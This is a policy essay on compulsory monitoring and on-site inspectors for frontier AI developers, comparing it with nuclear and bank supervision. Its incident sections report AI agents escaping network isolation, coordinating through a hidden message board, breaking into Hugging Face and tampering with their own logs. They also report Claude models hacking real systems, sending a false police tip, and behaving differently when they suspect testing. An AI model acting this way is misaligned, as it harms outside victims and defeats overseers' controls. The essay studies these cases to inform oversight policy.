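# Mandatory monitoring of frontier AI developers and regulators stationed on site

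## Frontier AI developers and the oversight they face today

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few in the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements under which a federal office tests their models, and three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. No American law requires government officials to be stationed at these companies, as they are at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, but there are now proposals to change that.

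The state laws define frontier developers by computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of the three, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. The law applies once a company begins a run of that size, long before it has anything to sell. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses a tenth of California's computing threshold.

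### From training to release

A developer starts building a model with a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on a very large body of text and other data. In further rounds of training, the developer adjusts the model on chosen examples or rewards it for good results. The developer saves copies along the way and can test any of them. Once a copy looks useful, the company deploys it internally, meaning its own staff start using it for software, data analysis and research into the next model. Later a few outside partners get access, and then paying customers and the public. After release, the company watches for faults and misuse, and often keeps modifying the model.

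An outsider could review the plan for a training run, the saved copies, the decision to let staff use the model, the finished version before release, or incidents afterwards. US rules mostly apply around release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it requires a public report on each new model only when the company deploys it. A company can therefore use a model for its own research indefinitely without publishing a report on it.

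That gap matters more as companies use their own models for more of their work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous levels of capability before they go on sale. ARI would therefore broaden the definition of "deployment" to include internal use, and would have developers report to the government every quarter how far AI has automated their own research.

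### Publishing, testing, auditing and supervising

People use "oversight" to mean at least four different activities. To distinguish them, suppose a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before staff may use it, and to lock away any model that scores above a set threshold.

If the company publishes that promise in a safety framework, its document on which risks it tests for and how it will respond, outsiders know what it has promised but not whether it keeps the promise. Testing the model would show only whether that model scored above the line on the day of the test. In an audit, an auditor checks the company's conduct against a stated standard at a set time, say the following spring, and may find that it skipped the hacking test on two models out of five. A public official who supervises the company doesn't have to wait for a set time, and can ask for the test results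 this week, ask why they are late, and use discretion in acting on the answer.

None of these can replace the others. ARI argues for both tests and examinations because a test can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and an examination of the company can reveal that nobody ran the test. An audit is also limited by the standard it applies, since a company can fully comply with a framework that requires little. ARI would therefore let private auditors judge whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

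Monitoring can also be voluntary or compulsory, and remote or on site, in any combination. A company can invite outside assessors into its offices, as Anthropic has done with the evaluation nonprofit METR, and can later withdraw the invitation. A state can compel a company to submit documents without sending officials to its offices. When a developer makes an auditor read documents in a locked room on its premises, the purpose is to protect the documents, so physical presence alone does not amount to supervision. A resident inspector, as nuclear and banking regulators use the term, is a public official stationed on site whom the company is compelled to accept.

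### What three states require

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their text. Each requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and report what the laws call critical safety incidents. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

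The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The starting dates given below for the Illinois law come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

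| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Senate-passed text) |
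| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, California's officials see what the companies write for them. They receive summaries of the internal-use assessments, not the assessments themselves. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may name another "reasonable schedule". A developer may also black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes. It must keep the full version for five years, but the act gives no official a right to read it. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model can count without a victim, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

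SB 53 does not let officials enter a developer's offices, question its staff or run its models. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, and can then use the usual court powers to demand documents. But someone has to suspect a violation first, and that person is most likely to be an employee. The act protects staff who work on these risks if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

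In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe California's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. As written, the statute develops the trust much more fully than the verification. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

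New York has come closer to creating a regulator. The RAISE Act sets up a standing office, charges large developers for its costs, and forbids them to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Each company must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries. The office can write rules that add to what companies must report, without another vote in the legislature. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act does not provide for examinations like those the office's parent department carries out at banks. Earlier drafts provided for third-party audits and whistleblower protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version left both out.

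Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it published with redactions, but it may forbid copying, limit note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

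The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Senate text keeps the redactions in place even then. The auditor, a private contractor, therefore has a fuller view of the company than the state does. The audit also checks compliance with the act, which lets the developer set the danger thresholds in its own framework.

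### Federal testing and the June 2026 order

The federal government examines frontier models most closely through agreements between their developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of 5 May 2026, announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

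By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse requests. No state law gives officials that kind of access. NIST describes evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, all of which depend on the developer's consent. CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model, and any improvements made in response to its findings are voluntary. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that the work largely concerns national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that an office serving as industry's main point of contact in government is poorly suited to be an independent evaluator.

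A second voluntary channel comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury and the security agencies to develop a classified method for measuring how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a framework that the agencies were to design within 60 days, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The section of the order that covers these measures states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

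Before the end of the month, the government was holding models back anyway. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and has since joined OpenAI, described the events in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. OpenAI appeared to be releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small set of US companies, at the government's request. Ball called this a de facto licensing regime in which nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to show to win approval. He also cited reports that CAISI's staff, the government's most experienced model testers, had been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

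Ball's account calls for some caution because his employer had a product at stake. But ARI, which wants binding federal standards, said much the same in August, that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The restrictions did not keep every such model off the market permanently. Anthropic made a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available on 9 November 2026, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

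In practice, then, the US government has been able to stop a release, whatever the order says about licensing. That power is considerable, but it applies at the end of the process. An official who can refuse a release may know very little about how the company's staff used the model in the preceding months, or whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework. The June order gives the government early access to a model if the developer agrees, but no right to examine the developer.

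The European Union's AI Office has held compulsory powers over these companies since 2 August 2026. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic face two questions. The first is whether inspectors should work inside frontier developers, where they could see internal deployment as it happens, or whether reports, tests and audits from outside are enough. If inspectors should be inside, the second question is whether placing them there requires new legislation or existing powers already allow it.

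## The arguments for and against compulsory monitoring

Whether inspectors should work inside frontier developers depends partly on why governments would monitor these companies by law. Supporters give several reasons, some much better than others, and most support a legal right to information more clearly than they support stationing an official at the company.

### Governments know too little to write good rules

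Developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and how staff use them. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, argues that rigid rules written without this knowledge will soon be out of date, because the technology changes quickly and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. He wants officials to learn first. The law would require a company to accept supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a model above a set size. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the company's work, safety measures and test results. If something worried them, they could ask for internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could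 delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

Officials' discretion makes this approach flexible, but it also creates most of the dangers that Wills concedes. Supervisors may act arbitrarily, or defer too much to companies that can offer them far better salaries. Companies may not know what they must do to comply. The mandate may spread to lesser problems, and an agency that holds several developers' secrets will attract hackers. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

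There is some reason to doubt that supervision would work. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, points out that even people inside AI companies are still learning what their systems can do. A bank examiner can usually find someone at the bank who understands a loan, but an AI supervisor may ask a question that nobody at the company can answer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar objection to proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building AI. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without settling that question.

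Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan treat the same uncertainty as a reason to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the chief task of a frontier AI regime, at least for now, is arguably to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. This answers Lorica's question fairly well for monitoring. An official can ask how staff use coding agents without first deciding whether the answer amounts to self-improvement, whereas a ban can't apply until self-improvement is defined.

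The reply is a much stronger argument for letting regulators inspect developers than for letting them order changes, because officials who cannot identify a danger will struggle to decide how much of it to allow. But waiting for clear evidence is also risky. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that regulators should concentrate now on the few most capable developers. She warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because nobody has yet seen a "warning shot" in those areas.

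### Some of the risk comes before release

Testing at release is based on the assumption that the danger begins when customers get the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the version a company uses internally can differ from the one it sells. Customers get a version that refuses harmful requests, through an interface that limits and records what they do. The version staff use may comply with any request, and it may be able to change the company's code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems.

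Outsiders also learn about faults in a public product because users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model in internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to ask about, but only oversight could compel a company to provide it. The summaries that California and New York require help only partly, because neither law defines which changes to a system call for a new disclosure between reports. A developer can also keep modifying an internal model without the fixed versions that customers expect.

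Anthropic assesses this danger in its April 2026 risk report, which considers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. When Kwon and Casper surveyed the rules in January, the argument was still mostly about what might happen, but by the end of July there were real cases to examine.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

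In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. They used an internal software store as a message board, leaving files there for each other. In July, during a test of hacking ability, agents used a rebuilt version of the board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was available only inside OpenAI.

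Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of this long before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders of the July security response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move around the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

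The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI found out well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on the 21st.

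An independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of that activity but acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

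Of the 2026 incidents, this one most supports having a monitor on site. About six weeks before the attack, some people at OpenAI had information that their colleagues needed. An inspector who regularly talked to both the research and security teams might have combined what each knew, and the inspector's job would not have depended on the test going ahead. However, OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the system better than any visitor would have, reviewed the June alert and let the test continue. An inspector might well have accepted their explanation.

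A strict reporting rule could have given officials the same warning without anyone on site. If the law had required OpenAI to report any unauthorised internet access by a model, even an unreleased one, the May observation would have qualified. But the rule would have worked only if the team that saw the event had recognised it as reportable and reported it. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not have helped, because it applies only once a model is on the market.

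### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems. In one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

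Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models were using, had left the connection open, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July, then published its account three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

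An inspector at Anthropic could not have learned of the fault by talking to staff, because nobody there knew about it. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have revealed it, but a visiting inspector could have done that too. The environment also belonged to Irregular, so an inspector based at Anthropic might have been stationed in the wrong place.

An inspector also could not have found the incidents by reading transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Only software can read on that scale. An official could more realistically make sure that the company runs such searches regularly and review the results. The problem also extends beyond two companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports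 that Meta, too, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The false police tip was much less harmful, but the delay was longer. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that on 18 July, during an automated test on randomly chosen websites, a Claude model sent a Philadelphia police site a message written as if from someone who might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

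An official on site probably would not have shortened the 72 days, since Anthropic's own search in July had not found the tip. The nine days after the discovery could have been shortened, because an official with access to the company's list of incidents could have known the same day. A remote official with the same access could have known just as soon, and a legal deadline could have required Anthropic to tell the police directly. On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

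### Liability and market pressure

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks that governments need no new laws for AI and that market forces can manage its risks, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same speech, adds that Huang calls safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one and says that a company that isn't sure its product is safe should not release it.

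Huang wants to keep existing laws. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that in an interview he opposed any exemption for AI firms from liability or antitrust law and supported rules for particular products such as self-driving cars. Nvidia has a large interest in the question because it sells the chips that developers train on, and in September it bought Hugging Face for $13 billion.

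Liability has an advantage over supervision because it doesn't require officials to predict the danger. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for the danger, and its engineers are better placed than officials to find it. Lorica worries that courts will struggle to divide blame between the developer of a model and the business that uses it. That difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the incidents of 2026, because the developers were running the models themselves.

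But people can't sue over an injury they don't know about. The organisations that Anthropic reached did not know a Claude model had been in their systems until Anthropic looked for the evidence and told them. Customers can't punish a company for conduct they can't see, either. Huang's advice to hold back an unsafe product also hardly applies to the models that did the damage in July, some of which their developers never planned to release.

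Existing law can eventually force information out of a company. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Both steps came after OpenAI had gone public. Wills briefly raises a further problem, that ordinary liability is poorly suited to harm on the scale of a whole society. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Insurance might help with smaller losses, though Lorica doubts that insurers have enough history to price the risk. Liability therefore seems to complement monitoring rather than replace it, since monitoring can uncover the facts that a lawsuit needs.

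### Companies and models can prepare for a fixed check

If a company knows months ahead what it must report, it can work on the report instead of the underlying problem. A legal threshold for training computation would also give developers an incentive to keep models just below it, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a California bill of that year. Such a threshold can miss an important model even if the developer did not intend to avoid the law.

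Supervisors can ask unexpected questions, which are harder for a company to prepare for. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters who chooses the questions. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of 7 to 13 July, so their assignment excluded the warnings of May and June. OpenAI covered the earlier months in its own report, but Forlini notes that the report left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. There may have been innocent reasons for both choices, but a supervisor could have chosen the dates and demanded the prompt.

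Answering open-ended questions costs companies more than filling in a standard form, and large companies can more easily hire people to do it. Critics of regulation fear that this will entrench the biggest firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan would limit the problem by covering only companies whose total spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A start-up would then face no extra burden until it was spending on a similar scale. A threshold based on a single model's training computation would cover more and more firms as computing became cheaper.

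Exempting small companies from monitoring deals with the cost to them better than it deals with large companies' influence over the rules. Anthropic has called for AI companies to set safety standards jointly, and Ingham reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, objects. If the largest firms write the standards, they can favour themselves even under a law that exempts everyone else. Public officials could set the standards instead, although companies may gain influence over those officials too.

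Another weakness of tests is that the model may detect that it is being tested. The news service of the Indian brokerage Upstox describes Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes reasoned about whether it was being evaluated. When it suspected a test, it generally followed safety expectations more closely, though Anthropic called the effect "moderate". Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves the rest of the time. Anthropic said this was not preventing it from learning about important problems, partly because it also had interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and evidence from real use in pilot deployments. This gives some support to continuous monitoring, since Anthropic was relying on evidence from outside the test.

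A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation can also be dangerous. One of the Claude models that reached the internet in 2026 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, according to CyberScoop. A reassuring test of the product would therefore have revealed very little about how the same model behaved in OpenAI's research environment.

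Records of ordinary use are therefore valuable, but they aren't foolproof. Forlini reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with the logs of their own actions. The outside investigators also found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading automated checks. This may support the use of human inspectors, or it may only mean that few humans were watching.

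### Promises that rivals do not share

A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. It may also fall behind in research if the rival uses its best model to build the next one. Kwon and Casper think companies will find this advantage too valuable to give up. A legal duty avoids this problem by applying to all companies at once.

Events in 2026 only partly support the argument. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed the release of its Astra model. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. No law forced either decision, and OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search. But these companies acted when a serious incident had the whole industry's attention. It would be risky to assume they would do the same over a vague warning like the one in late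 May, when a pause would have been most useful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies can work together on safety. Huang opposes such waivers, and there is good reason to be wary of letting competitors coordinate. Compulsory monitoring would partly avoid the dispute, because companies would not have to agree with one another on a duty the state imposed on all of them.

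Opponents can apply the same logic to countries. If American developers accept a burden that Chinese developers do not, the United States is like the company that alone keeps its promise. How much this matters depends on the burden. Answering an official's questions takes staff time but does not stop a training run. Lorica thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition, but he calls short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise. In OpenAI's case, the breach itself delayed its models.

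A more serious version of the China objection is that an agency collecting technical details from every leading developer would give foreign spies a single place to steal them. Wills accepts that supervisors would become a target and asks for strong protections. Officials could also leave the most sensitive material at the companies and examine it there. These measures would not reduce the risk from Chinese models, which American inspectors could not see.

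### Monitoring without a power to stop

People who want to pause or ban the most advanced AI development object that monitoring does too little. They argue that officials who can watch but not intervene may reassure the public without making anything safer. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. An inspector with no authority could have disagreed with them but could not have stopped the test.

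Wills avoids this problem by giving supervisors the power to intervene as well as observe. Advocates of a pause also need monitoring, since nobody can confirm that a company has stopped training a model without some way to see what it is doing. The objection is therefore an argument against monitoring as a final settlement, but not against building the ability to monitor.

A regulator with the power to stop work would still have to act quickly enough. Much of the damage at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web, and no agency that had to write a letter and wait for a reply could have prevented it. Only the developer's own staff and automatic systems can respond that fast. OpenAI has since promised that its systems will alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the work if a problem remains unresolved. An official's authority would have mattered more in the weeks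 before, when there was time to ask why agents were reaching the internet and to suspend the tests until the cause was known.

### What requires a law, and what requires an office

The case for compulsory monitoring is strongest where a company controls both the evidence and the decision to share it. This includes internal deployment, incidents that the victims haven't noticed, and reports in which the company chooses what to include. A company that grants access voluntarily may withdraw it just when the findings become awkward. The competitive argument is also a reason to impose the same duty on every frontier developer, though it doesn't determine what that duty should be.

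Officials could do nearly all of this monitoring remotely. They can demand documents, question staff by video and receive incident reports within hours, and some bank supervisors already work mainly from their own offices. Models may recognise when they are being tested, which is a reason to give officials continuous access to records of ordinary use, but software has to search most of those records wherever the officials sit.

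Physical presence has two more specific advantages. Inspectors can examine material on the company's premises that may be too dangerous to send to a government office, such as a model's weights or an unreleased model without safeguards, though regular visits might be enough for that. A permanent post makes more sense for hearing about things that nobody has written down or thought to report, such as the message board in late May. Among the incidents of 2026 described here, that is the only clear example of staff knowing something that a resident inspector might have heard in time, and the inspector would still have had to see its importance when OpenAI's own people did not.

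## How resident inspectors work in nuclear power and banking

Nuclear and banking regulators both assign officials to watch a single plant or bank, and most proposals for AI inspectors borrow from one or the other. Both have long had to deal with inspectors who hear about a problem but don't realise that it matters. Each has also had a serious failure at a plant or bank its inspectors were watching, and official inquiries later established in some detail what the inspectors had known.

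### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Until the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected nuclear power plants by sending inspectors from five regional offices. These inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants and the rest preparing for inspections and evaluating the results, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. NRC staff told the agency's Commissioners that this approach relied heavily on the plants' own records because inspectors had few chances to check things for themselves.

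In 1974 the US government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors were based near four reactor sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the idea in 1977 and began assigning inspectors to 20 sites. The programme sped up after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

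Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Federal regulations require the company to give them a free office on site. Once inspectors have met the plant's rules on security and radiation, the company must immediately give them the same access as a regular employee. Plant staff must not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

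On a given day an inspector may read the control-room log, walk through part of the plant, watch staff test or repair important equipment, and check whether the company has fixed problems that its employees reported. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the inspector. Specialists from the regional office come to examine particular systems, and the NRC publishes its assessments every quarter, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. To protect inspectors' independence, the NRC limits them to seven years at a plant and discourages them from socialising with plant employees.

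An inspector who finds a fault raises it with the plant's operators and, if it matters for safety, with NRC managers. Since April 2000 the agency has graded findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. Any finding above green leads to extra inspections. The managers decide whether to take enforcement action. They can order a plant to shut down at once, or write to the company with conditions for restarting. They may also accept a lesser step than an order if the company offers further assurances, as they did at Davis-Besse.

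### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, cools its reactor with water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Dozens of metal nozzles carry control rods through the reactor's steel lid. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and flash to steam, leaving behind acid that can corrode the steel. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle saw it tip sideways, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Beside it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

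The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Signs of a leak had been accumulating for years. Plant staff had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times after fixing what they thought was the main cause. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes needed replacing every day. From May 1999 the filters were collecting a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory found contained rust, probably from a very small steam leak. Staff also found acid deposits on the head itself during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000.

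The resident inspectors knew most of this. Five consecutive inspection reports of theirs, covering February to September 1999, discussed matters related to the leak. Their supervisor at the regional office recorded the symptoms in his logbook for about three years, and he said he usually raised such issues at a daily meeting with managers. But the company offered plausible explanations, such as a leaking safety valve or leaking joints above the head, and the NRC did not question them closely enough. In 1999 plant staff inspected the joints and found no leak, but many of them continued to blame the joints.

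In spring 2000 the senior resident inspector learned that there were acid deposits on the reactor head. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later said he remembered white crystals and nothing to suggest a significant quantity. He had also trusted the company to deal with the deposits, because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably the year before. One of the company's reports described an estimated 15 gallons of red-brown deposits and included photographs, but the inspector was not certain which report he had read.

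Visiting inspectors did not catch the problem either. One examined another part of the head the same week plant staff filmed the deposits, and later could not recall seeing any acid there. In 2001 a team came to check how well the plant fixed its own problems. It chose its cases from a list of short summaries and passed over this one, whose summary left out the colour and quantity of the deposits. The company's internal auditors praised its engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head, but had looked at neither the head nor the film. The cleaning had stopped before all the acid was gone, partly to keep to the schedule.

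No one at the NRC saw the hole before March 2002, although its inspectors had seen nearly all the evidence for a leak and failed to put it together or follow it up. The NRC task force thought the resident inspectors were uniquely placed to do so, and that by spring 2000 they knew most, if not all, of what they needed. Stationing them at the plant had therefore given the NRC information, but no one used it to find the hole.

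An NRC request to the whole industry led to the discovery of the cavity at Davis-Besse. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has reactors from the same manufacturer, found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The NRC asked other plants to check theirs, and workers at Davis-Besse found the cavity while repairing cracks that this check had revealed.

The check could have come sooner. The NRC wanted high-risk plants to finish theirs by the end of 2001, but Davis-Besse's owner proposed waiting until its next refuelling in the spring. NRC staff began preparing an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December. The company then supplied more information, and the agency let the reactor run until 16 February, with extra precautions. The agency was stricter after the discovery. In a letter of 13 March, the NRC (2002) set out what the company had to do, including getting the agency's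 approval before restarting.

The NRC had a procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes like the one at Davis-Besse. It was optional, inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use. A similar argument came up in March 2026 over a proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, which Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. Officials said the cuts would not affect the resident inspectors, and one defended them by saying that inspections of mature programmes no longer turn up much. That may be true, but a lack of findings is weak evidence of safety. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and under the new grading system it had made no findings there about the leak.

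### Examiners at large banks

The largest American banks also have officials assigned only to them, but these officials mostly read and talk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, tends to keep examiners permanently in the offices of the biggest. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, as well as some state-chartered banks. In 2014 it had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important holding companies. Smaller banks get much less attention. Examinations are normally 12 months apart, but a bank with good ratings and less than $6 billion in assets may go 18 months, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

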